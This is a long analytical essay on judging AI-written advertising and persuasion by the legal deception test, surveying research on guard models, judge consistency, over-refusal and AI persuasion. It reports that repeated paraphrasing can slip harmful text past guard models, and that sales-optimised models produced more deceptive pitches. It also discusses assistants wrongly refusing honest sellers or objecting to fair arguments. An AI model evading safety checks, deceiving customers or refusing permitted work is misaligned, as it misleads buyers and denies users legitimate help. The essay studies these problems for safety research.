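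OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for the public, describes the change as focusing training on the safety of the output rather than on deciding from the input whether to refuse. The legal test also focuses on the output, but OpenAI's experiments didn't measure what a third person would believe after reading an answer. They covered illegal activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information, and for illegal activity they measured harm by whether an answer would make wrongdoing materially easier.

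OpenAI's method also gives the request some weight of its own. If a user clearly states a harmful purpose, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be allowed. An equivalent rule for advertising would make sense in extreme cases. For example, an assistant need not write even harmless puffery for someone who says they plan to take pensioners' money and send them nothing.

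### Later tests of the idea

Judging models by their outputs has not stopped wording from affecting their responses. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 sets of requests, each based on one task. Each set contains a harmless, a malicious and an ambiguous version of the request, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. Fraud and deception is one of the seven kinds of harm it covers.

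They tested 20 models from several companies. On average, a model answered all five wordings of an ambiguous request safely 53% of the time and all five unsafely 21% of the time. In another 25% of cases, it gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest for answers that were both safe and helpful, at only 0.56 out of 1. Newer models have since replaced it. The averages don't measure how well safe completions work as a training method, because developers trained most of the models in other ways.

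Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the ambiguous requests that it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose the right approach, a limited answer or a refusal, but hadn't followed it when writing. This supports checking the draft itself, not just the plan for it.

They also found that answers discussing the risky topic only in general terms were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers, at 52%. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with it concretely were unsafe 19% of the time. These figures depend on an automated grader, which was least accurate on ambiguous requests. Its harm ratings for those requests differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a single human.

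Vagueness would be an even worse safeguard in advertising than in answers about explosives, where removing details usually makes an answer less useful to a criminal. In the supplement ad, "clinically tested" misleads readers because it leaves out how many people were tested and that there was no control group, so a draft that includes those details is safer.

Two other methods apply when a model is about to refuse or has just refused. *RISA* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's first response and corrects its refusal behavior without retraining the model. This is close to drafting first and judging afterwards, and it could help the seller who asked for a killer ad. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. That would suit the polite seller, who should get draft C along with the refusal.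 It wouldn't correct a mistaken refusal, though the seller might be satisfied with the alternative.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the difference is that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create but less to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

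A simple calculation shows what this means for an assistant. Let F be the cost of creating a rule or standard, u the average cost of applying it once, and n the number of times it is applied. The total cost is F + n × u. If the rule costs more to create but less to apply, it is cheaper overall when:

n > (F(rule) − F(standard)) / (u(standard) − u(rule))

Suppose a detailed rule costs $10,000 more to write than a standard and saves 10 cents of computing per request. Without counting mistakes, it pays for itself after 100,000 requests, which a popular assistant might receive in a day. But a filter that turns away honest sellers or lets draft B through repeats those mistakes at the same scale. If they cost more than 10 cents per request on average, the rule never recovers its extra cost.

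Kaplow also treats timing and complexity as separate questions, since a law can be fixed in advance and still be detailed. This helps explain why a list of forbidden words works so badly while the UCPD's list of forbidden practices works fairly well. Both are rules, but the list of words is too simple to distinguish a deceptive advertisement from a lively one.

The FTC publishes the reasons for its decisions, so later advertisers can read them. An assistant makes a similar, smaller decision when it applies a standard to a seller's draft, but nobody publishes that decision, and there is a risk that the next model will decide differently.

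*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of disagreement. Five open models were asked whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in more than 85%.

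They expressed the amount of disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Here P(v) is the share of judges who reached verdict v. With logarithms in base 2, D is 0 if all five judges agree and about 0.97 if they split three to two. He and colleagues then told the judges how to interpret the principles, using methods adapted from how courts interpret statutes, such as reading a text narrowly or according to its purpose. Disagreement generally fell, although for some principles only a few methods helped.

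One of the worst principles required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is far vaguer than anything in the Deception Statement. Models would probably agree more often about whether readers will take "clinically tested" to mean "proven". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more generally that developers should borrow the law's methods of interpretation as well as its rules, because their specifications often illustrate a broad principle with only a few short scenarios. Advertising law has many decided cases, and a model that knows why "Danish pastry" was acceptable and Kraft's "five ounces" was not has more guidance than the word "deceptive" alone provides.

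Technology may eventually make the choice between rules and standards less stark. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predicted that machines would turn broad legal goals into specific commands for each situation, or "micro-directives". An assistant does something similar when it tells the seller to put "no comparison group" beside the 12-minute figure. The instruction is as clear as a rule, even though it comes from a standard. But a machine can't translate a legal goal exactly if the law leaves it as inexact as the FTC's "significant minority".

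### A combined design

An assistant can use fixed bans for a few practices and the standard for everything else, much as the UCPD does. Good candidates for a ban are practices that are deceptive on almost any facts and that an assistant can recognize from the conversation:

- writing a review by an invented customer for publication as genuine
- making up a trial, a statistic or an expert's endorsement and presenting it as real
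- announcing a deadline or a shortage that the user has admitted is false
- posing as a bank, a public body or another organization without its permission

Like most of Annex I, each entry describes a practice rather than its wording. The phrases "for publication as genuine" and "presenting it as real" keep the ban from covering novels and staff training. For these practices, the assistant has no reason to weigh the evidence or estimate how many readers would be misled. A fixed ban also gives users a clear answer in advance, which is most useful when honest users lose little from the ban.

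For other requests, the assistant would go through the six steps, taking more care where a mistake would harm readers more. Similarly, the FTC's policy is to examine a case closely before bringing a complaint about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who depends on repeat customers has little reason to mislead them. An assistant can therefore write "the best cheese toastie in Leeds" without asking any questions, but it should ask about the evidence for a sleep supplement because buyers can't easily judge its effects.

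Some questions will come up so often that the developer should settle them once. If thousands of sellers want to write "clinically tested" based on a trial with no control group, a written answer would mean that each model doesn't have to work it out again, and different models would be more likely to agree. The answer has to include the facts that justify it. If the developer shortened it to a ban on the words "clinically tested", the assistant would also refuse companies that had run a proper trial.

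## How consistently models judge whether a text misleads

An assistant that checks its own draft against the legal test needs a reliable judge. If the judge's verdict changes with the draft's phrasing, the check only replaces sensitivity to the wording of the request with sensitivity to the wording of the answer.

Developers already use models to judge finished text. A guard model, for example, is a separate model that reads an assistant's answer and scores how safe it is. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of how unstable these scores can be. A guard model scored two refusals, giving "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 out of 1 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which is below the 0.5 cutoff for safe text. The word "unsafe" presumably lowered the second score.

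The researchers had a small language model answer prompts from a collection about toxic language, paraphrase each answer, and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then scored the answers and remaining paraphrases with six open guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families, and counted how often at least one paraphrase moved an answer across the cutoff between safe and unsafe. This happened to less than 1% of the answers that a guard model had first scored as clearly safe, but to 36% to 75% of those first scored as clearly unsafe, depending on the model. The clearly unsafe group was probably small, and the chance that any single paraphrase succeeds is lower than these figures. Still, someone willing to reword a harmful text repeatedly could often get it past the check.

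Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to score paraphrases alike. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, training minimizes the average distance from a shared target t:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

Training the models toward the average score taught them to rate nearly everything as safe, which reduced both the flips and the accuracy. A more cautious target that ignored outliers worked better. It was the 25th percentile of the scores when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the 75th when a few scored much less safe, and about the 40th otherwise.

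This cut flips by roughly half or more for most of the models. The larger Granite Guardian's average flip rate fell from 28% to 9%, and the larger Llama Guard's from 45% to 25%. Accuracy on a separate human-labeled test rose by one to three percentage points for five models and barely changed for the sixth. The results were more mixed when the paraphrases came in styles the models hadn't trained on, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips fell for all six models on clearly unsafe answers but rose for three on clearly safe ones.

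The filter that decided which paraphrases were equivalent is the weak point. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs it accepted to be close in meaning. One accepted paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows some people in. Some of the flips are therefore reasonable responses to a change of meaning, which the training taught the models to ignore. This would be a serious fault in a judge of advertising. A loose filter could easily accept "made from five ounces of milk" and "has the calcium of five ounces of milk" as paraphrases, although only the first was true of Kraft's cheese.

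These guard models judged toxicity, which is often visible in the text. Whether an advertisement misleads also depends on facts outside the text, so there is little reason to expect models to judge deception more consistently than toxicity without special training.

### Training a model to win customers

A judge's errors matter more if something pushes the writer toward deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for customers does this. They had two small open models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each write pairs of sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, with instructions to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, read each pair, commented on it and chose what to buy.

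The researchers trained the models in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the customers' comments, with both goals weighted equally:

L(second method) = L(winning pitch) + L(comments)

They then compared each trained model with its original version. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked for misrepresentation in pitches for 1,024 new products, using a question modeled on Section 5 of the FTC Act. The table gives the average of three runs of the check.

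| Model | Training | Share of contests won against the original | Pitches flagged before | Pitches flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

El and Zou summarize this as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different rows. Llama gained 6.3 points from training on winning pitches, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise came with the other method and amounts to about three more flagged pitches per thousand. In two of the three runs, the check flagged exactly 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training with that method, so the whole rise comes from the third run.

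The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, income and similar traits, Llama's rate under the second method rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training, and it rose in every run. All eight average rates across both audiences increased. But Qwen's largest relative increase, 57%, came with almost no gain in sales, so the deception can't simply be what persuaded the customers.

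Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This shows that the pitches appeal to people but doesn't show that they misled anyone. The participants saw only the two pitches and had no way to notice an invented detail.

### What the misrepresentation check measured

The check asked GPT-4o whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" conduct that was probably unfair or deceptive. That question suits advertisements poorly, because a pitch that lies about a product doesn't recommend lying. A model that applied the question literally would let the pitch pass. The question also leaves out most of the legal test, including what readers would believe and whether that belief would affect their choice.

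El and Zou validated the check on 20 pitches that people had labeled by hand. It caught eight of the ten that the annotators considered misrepresentation and wrongly flagged none of the others. They report this as an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) = 16 / (16 + 0 + 2) = 0.89

That is a good score on a sample in which half the pitches were misleading, but in the experiment the check flagged only one to four pitches in a hundred. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pitches are misleading and the check catches 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 980 honest pitches, it raises about 20 false alarms, so most of its flags are wrong. The sample's ten honest pitches are far too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%.

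One of their examples shows how much a verdict depends on the judge's idea of deception. The original pitch for a Garmin watch case, written by Llama or Qwen, didn't mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the model wrote that the case was "made from high-quality materials". After training on comments as well, it mentioned a "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description doesn't mention silicone.

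El and Zou place "high-quality materials" in a gray area that leans toward misrepresentation. An advertising lawyer might well call it puffery, since it is vague praise that shoppers expect from any seller. That judgment could change if the case cost three times as much as its rivals and the pitch gave the materials as the reason. The silicone claim is more serious because it is specific and a buyer could rely on it. It isn't necessarily false, since many watch cases are made of silicone, but the model had no basis for it. An assistant could avoid this problem by asking the seller what the case is made of.

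The same paper includes a check for whether an election speech uses charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken". This is close to a list of suspect phrases, even though a capable model applies it to a finished text. Moving the check to the output helps little if it still depends on particular words.

### Agreement with a developer's own rules

A developer that wrote the legal test into its rules would want its model to follow the test and to recognize violations of it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) call this three-way consistency, meaning that a company's published rules, its model's answers and its model's judgments of those answers all agree. They took 46 rules from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 that Google wrote for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. They used GPT-4.1 to help generate 20 prompts to test each rule. Sixteen models answered the prompts,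 and three models, one from each company, judged whether the answers complied.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's 74%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google's 64%. These figures average the verdicts of all three judges, so they don't show separately how each model judged itself. They come from prompts chosen to draw out violations, and all three companies have since replaced these models.

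Gemini was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and their scores for the same model and rules could differ by more than nine percentage points. Both also slightly favored their own answers under their own companies' rules. An assistant that judges its own drafts may have the same bias.

An OpenAI rule required models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and to admit their lack of expertise. When a test prompt described someone unconscious beside a swimming pool and asked for CPR instructions, the models gave them, and all the judges marked the answers as violations. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges applied the rule's wording and missed its purpose. The wording is much of the problem, since it does limit models to generic advice. But the failure is especially relevant to a legal test, because a judge that reads this literally could also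 approve a misleading advertisement if every sentence in it was literally true.

The researchers compared the judges with people by asking three paid annotators to rate 60 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 between pairs of annotators, and from −0.09 to 0.34 between annotators and model judges. These values are low partly because most answers complied. If two people each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so even 84% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11. The models agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but that is a low standard, because if people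 can't agree on what a rule requires, their labels can't show that a model has understood it.

### Models as readers

The net impression test starts with predicting what readers will infer, and recent models seem good at this. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) collected 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had examined, most of them about politics, health or the economy. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, received each claim and a short description of its context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. The models' accounts of what a reader would conclude fully matched the reference answer 84% to 97% of the time.

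The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled, for example by omission, exaggeration or an inference the evidence didn't support. Claude Fable 5 did best, with an average F1 of 0.52 across the categories. The models did worst at recognizing messages that weren't misleading, with F1 scores from 0.03 to 0.39. An assistant with this weakness might object to honest advertisements or approve misleading ones, since either error lowers this F1 score.

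Only 63 of the messages were not misleading, so a low score on that category is easy to get. Because GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reference answers, which people then checked and corrected, the high agreement about readers' conclusions is partly agreement between models. Yi didn't survey readers to find out what they believed.

The gap between the two results makes sense because the models had only the text, without the evidence needed to check it. A judge with the relevant facts can do well. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), a model that looked for deceptive AI answers matched human annotators with an F1 of 0.92, but it had access to the correct answer and the other model's reasoning. Sometimes the text alone is no help. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), neither people nor machines could distinguish fake product reviews from real ones.

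Style can also affect detection. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tested classifiers that detect advertisements hidden in AI-generated answers. Openly promotional advertisements were significantly easier to detect than subtle ones in 26 of 28 comparisons. The classifiers were looking for advertising rather than deception, but a judge of deception that relied on a promotional tone would also miss the understated clinical-trial line.

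The legal test also requires a judge to consider the audience without letting it affect their view of the facts. Examples in *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) suggest that smaller models do let the audience affect their view of the facts. When asked whether McDonald's and the band BTS had announced a meal together, two Qwen models changed their answers depending on the type of investor and the region mentioned in the prompt, while GPT-5 gave the same answer every time.

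### Simulated surveys

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes using models in place of survey respondents to estimate how ordinary people judge what is reasonable. A model asked directly what a reasonable person would think may repeat legal doctrine it has read, or give the answer the questioner seems to want. Arbel therefore treats each new session with a model as a separate participant and randomly assigns it one version of a scenario. No session has access to the others, so the model can't adjust its answers to make them look consistent.

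Arbel had models simulate nearly 10,000 decisions and reproduced the main patterns of three published studies of ordinary people's judgments. People think that a lie about a material detail undermines consent less than a lie about the essential nature of the transaction, even when they consider the detail more important to the person deceived. The models responded the same way, although this pattern is surprising enough that a model would be unlikely to get it from a textbook. Like ordinary people, the models also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair.

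Arbel suggests that regulators could use simulated readers to test disclosures before paying for a survey. An assistant could likewise "survey" simulated readers of a draft in seconds. But the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much they matter, and they exaggerated some effects and understated others. An assistant could therefore use simulated readers to find a possible false impression, but it shouldn't trust their percentages, because whether an advertisement misleads 4% or 24% of its readers can decide a case.

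In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) used the FTC's net impression standard to look for privacy policies that make a reassuring promise and undermine it elsewhere. For example, a policy might say "we do not sell your personal information" but also describe sharing data with advertisers. A majority vote of three models confirmed at least one such contradiction in 12.2% of 123 companies' policies. Seven months later, a different panel of models found 13.0% under the same procedure. The two rates are close, but Brackin didn't compare the verdicts with those of human experts, so both panels could be making the same mistakes. The rate also rose to 20.3% when the second panel considered pairs of statements that an earlier filter had excluded.

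### An experiment to compare the two approaches

None of this work directly compares refusals based on a request with judgments based on the legal test. An experiment could compare them using about 100 persuasion tasks. Researchers would write each request in five ways, from blunt to polite, while keeping the facts, the audience and the intended message the same. They would then repeat each request with the same wording but one decisive fact changed, for a total of 1,000 requests. For example, a supplement trial might have a control group in one version but not in the other.

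Two versions of the same model would answer the requests. One would decide from the request whether to comply, and the other would write a draft, apply the legal test to it, and then revise or decline. Each version would answer every request several times because its answers can vary by chance.

Advertising lawyers would then decide whether each text was deceptive, given the facts and a description of the audience but not the request or any sign of which version wrote the text. If the model had refused, they would decide whether an honest text could have met the request. Surveys of real readers, with control groups as in a copy test, would check a random sample of the texts and every text on which the lawyers disagreed.

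The results need at least four measures:

- how often each version produces a deceptive text
- how often it refuses when an honest text was possible
- how often all five wordings of a request get the same outcome
- how often the outcome changes when the decisive fact does

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's answers change with the wording of a request. A model that judges 90% of requests correctly, with its errors scattered at random, gets all five wordings right in only 59% of the groups (0.9⁵). A model that is wrong about every wording in 10% of the groups, and right about the rest, has the same accuracy but gets 90% of the groups entirely right. Users of the second model can't change its answer by rephrasing, and its developer can find the errors more easily. Consistency alone is also inadequate, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly consistent. Testing that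 model on the twins would reveal the problem, since its answers would never change with the facts.

Disagreement among the lawyers would limit what the experiment could show. Experienced readers disagreed about many of POM Wonderful's advertisements, so researchers should report how often the lawyers agree before scoring any model against their judgments. The advertisements would also have to be new, because a model that correctly classifies Kraft's commercials as misleading may only be reproducing the case from its training data.

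As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison, or figures on how often models agree with surveyed consumers about real advertisements. One starting point could be ParaGuard's groups of paraphrased requests, although they have no legal labels. The lawyers' work would be the main expense, but it could be reused for training. If the version that applied the legal test proved accurate but inconsistent, its developer could train it on groups of paraphrases that lawyers had confirmed were equivalent. This would avoid the main weakness in Pinneri and Louizos's method.

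## Persuasion that advertising law does not cover

The legal test applies only when there is a seller, a consumer and a product, and many persuasion requests involve none of these. A volunteer may want a leaflet that turns voters against a councillor, or a daughter may want a letter that persuades her father to stop driving. The supplement seller may want the three-in-the-morning message to insomniacs, which concerns a product but makes no false claim, so a deception test would not detect it.

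### Campaign speech

Suppose the leaflet reads, "Councillor Reed voted against library funding four times." Reed did cast those votes, but each was against an entire town budget, and Reed opposed two of the budgets because they gave libraries too little. Many readers will conclude that Reed wants to cut libraries. If the leaflet were an advertisement, the literal truth of the sentence would not be a defense.

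The FTC can't act against the leaflet because Section 5 covers commercial practices. The Deception Statement defines a material claim as one likely to affect a consumer's choice about a product, and a vote is not such a choice. Ordinary fraud law applies to someone who collects political donations and pockets them, but not to a misleading argument about a councillor.

Congress could pass a separate law for campaigns, but the First Amendment would probably prevent it from working like advertising law. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, misleading advertisements get no constitutional protection. The Court had explained four years earlier that advertisers can usually check facts about their own products, and that the profit motive makes them unlikely to stop advertising out of fear of regulation. But a campaign volunteer often argues about things that nobody can check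 yet, such as how a budget will affect a town, and might stop campaigning if a mistake could bring a penalty.

Courts give political speakers much more room for error than advertisers. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials who sue for defamation have had to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The FTC can get an order against an advertiser without such proof. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

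A dispute over Ohio's law against false statements about candidates shows why courts distrust such laws. In 2010 an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, planned billboards accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion", because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained, and a panel of the state elections commission found probable cause that the group had broken the law. The billboards never went up, and Driehaus lost the election. Whether the Act funded abortion depended on how one read its rules on subsidies, which the two sides disputed. A federal appeals court struck down the Ohio law in 2016. A net impression test would have given the commission even more power, because the commission would also have decided what the slogan implied.

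Lies about how to vote are different because an official can check a polling date without taking a side. In 2018 the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so OpenAI and Anthropic may apply any test they like to the Reed leaflet. They therefore have to decide whether the courts' reasons for caution also apply to them.

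### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

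| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

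The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. This also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect prediction).

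Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Advertising law assumes that consumers can't check a seller's evidence, and these participants were in much the same position.

The same group's three experiments in 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political positions, had already found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to pack its case with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. This may be because a model that has to produce many claims quickly gets more of them wrong, rather than because false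 claims persuade better. Either way, a volunteer who asks an assistant to "add more facts" to a leaflet has good reason to check them.

Other results make the threat look smaller. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and any effect on donations was no longer detectable. Participants had also agreed to a long conversation with a stranger for pay, which few voters would do. A leaflet gets less attention and can't answer the reader's objections. But campaign advertisements don't get 14 minutes of attention either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok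 the least.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI mainly restricts political messaging at scale. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and bars political advertisements from its platform. Bernard pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (June 2026) that OpenAI's formal policy went further and banned any use for political campaigning. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows this difference by defining campaigning as creating or distributing messages at scale.

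Under that definition, a person may get help with a speech, script or slogan that someone will deliver. A campaign may not use OpenAI's tools to produce emails, texts or posts at scale, tailor messages to groups of voters, choose who receives which message, or run a public chatbot. Tailored messages are banned even if a person reviews them. OpenAI also bans fake endorsements and fake letters from voters. It says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

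Anthropic used to ban all campaign and lobbying content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users found this hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The company replaced the ban with narrower rules against uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The *Usage Policy* now forbids false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies and voting procedures. It also forbids hiding who sponsors a message, inventing endorsements, and sending voters mass automated messages that conceal their artificial origin.

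The two companies would therefore treat the Reed leaflet differently. OpenAI's campaigning rule probably excludes a mass-produced leaflet against a candidate, even a fair one, but would let the volunteer draft a speech containing the Reed leaflet's misleading line. Anthropic would allow an honest leaflet in any quantity, but its policy prohibits the misleading line in either a leaflet or a speech. Anthropic has in effect adopted part of the consumer standard for politics, without the case law that defines "misleading" for advertisers.

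Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, which included requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Given such high scores, the test probably contained few cases as awkward as Reed's votes. The models' scores were somewhat lower, at 90% to 94%, in simulated influence operations, which are long conversations that imitate a bad actor's tactics step by step. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored lower on avoiding political manipulation than on OpenAI's rules overall.

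Clear violations of Anthropic's election rules appear to be rare. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke the rules in about 0.002% of them. But political use rises sharply near a vote. About 0.5% of US conversations in that sample concerned elections or voting, compared with more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

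### Should political messages meet the consumer standard?

The case for extending the standard is that a misled voter is as badly informed as a misled shopper, but can't undo the vote, and everyone else has to live with the result too. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if readers can't screen out false claims, accuracy depends on the people who build and deploy the models. Some legislators want to write part of this standard into law. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill that OpenAI supports, would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates for election activity. Because it covers only knowing distribution, the bill is much narrower than the FTC's test.

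Opponents reply that an assistant applying the full test would become an arbiter of contested opinion. In millions of private conversations, it would decide what a slogan implies, whether the implication is false, and whether a voter should care, without publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that developers could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. Current models also lack the skill to apply the test well. In Yi's tests, they did worst at recognizing messages that weren't misleading, so an assistant might keep objecting to fair arguments.

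The objection is strongest for predictions, values and the labels people put on policies. If the volunteer wants to write "Reed's budget will wreck this town", the assistant shouldn't demand evidence, because readers will recognize it as an opponent's opinion. The objection is much weaker for voting records, quotations and published figures. The assistant can point out that the four votes were against whole budgets and suggest "voted against four budgets that included library money", which keeps the criticism but removes the unfair insinuation.

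Someone still has to decide which implications to challenge, and that choice could be biased. A developer can check for bias by swapping the parties. If the assistant questions the line about Reed, it should also question an equally selective line that Reed's supporters write about the challenger. This resembles testing a model with paraphrases, but varies the politics instead of the phrasing.

### Letters to people the writer knows

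The daughter's letter involves no consumer or purchase. The obvious substitutes are its reader and any decision that matters to them, such as whether to keep driving, lend money or take back a partner. A false impression would then be material if it was likely to change that decision.

The reasonable consumer test fits less well because the daughter, unlike an advertiser, is writing to one man and knows that he dreads becoming a burden. If she exploits that fear, the fact that an average father would have been unmoved does not excuse her. Substantiation hardly fits, since nobody compiles evidence before telling a parent that they seem tired. She does need grounds for claims of hard fact, though. "Dr. Lewis says you must stop" is deceptive if Dr. Lewis never said it, even if her father should stop.

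One replacement for the whole test could be to ask whether a reader who knew the facts would object to how the writer influenced them. This question is close to the consent condition in Anthropic's definition of deception, and it often but not always gives the same answer as materiality.

| Message | Does a false impression change a decision? | Would the reader object to the method? |
|---|---|---|
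| An advertisement citing an invented trial | Yes | Yes |
| An actor pretending to sleep in an advertisement | No | No |
| "Come at eight, I need help with a table" (a surprise party) | Yes | Probably not |
| A love letter by an assistant, sent as the writer's own words | Perhaps not | Quite possibly |
| The three-in-the-morning message to insomniacs | No | Yes |

The last three rows are the reason to consider the new question. A materiality test alone would forbid the surprise party and allow the guilt-laden message. It might also allow the love letter, because the recipient may have done nothing differently and still feel cheated.

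The question also has weaknesses, since people object to honest persuasion too. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, used an experiment in the United States and Britain to study how people judge campaign outreach, and describe both a "persuasion penalty" and an "AI penalty". If any dislike counted as an objection, an assistant could hardly write a campaign speech. The father may also resent a fair letter because he wants to keep his car. The objection therefore has to concern the method rather than the request or its result. It also has to be one a reasonable person could hold, and this requirement brings back part of the consumer test.

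A worse problem is that some people don't object when they should. Someone who has lived for years with a controlling partner may think that guilt and threats are normal. An assistant that judged messages by predicting this person's reaction would approve the ones that harm them most. The assistant should instead imagine a reader who has the recipient's circumstances and knowledge but expects decent treatment.

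The assistant also knows the reader only through the writer, who wants something from the reader. It can't interview the father, but it can draft a letter that wouldn't lose its effect if he learned how it was written. The daughter might describe the scraped gatepost and the missed red light, say she is frightened, and offer to drive him on Thursdays. She could also ask him to take a driving assessment, which would give him a way to prove her wrong. All of this appeals to his feelings, and he can weigh each part.

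### Pressure without falsehood

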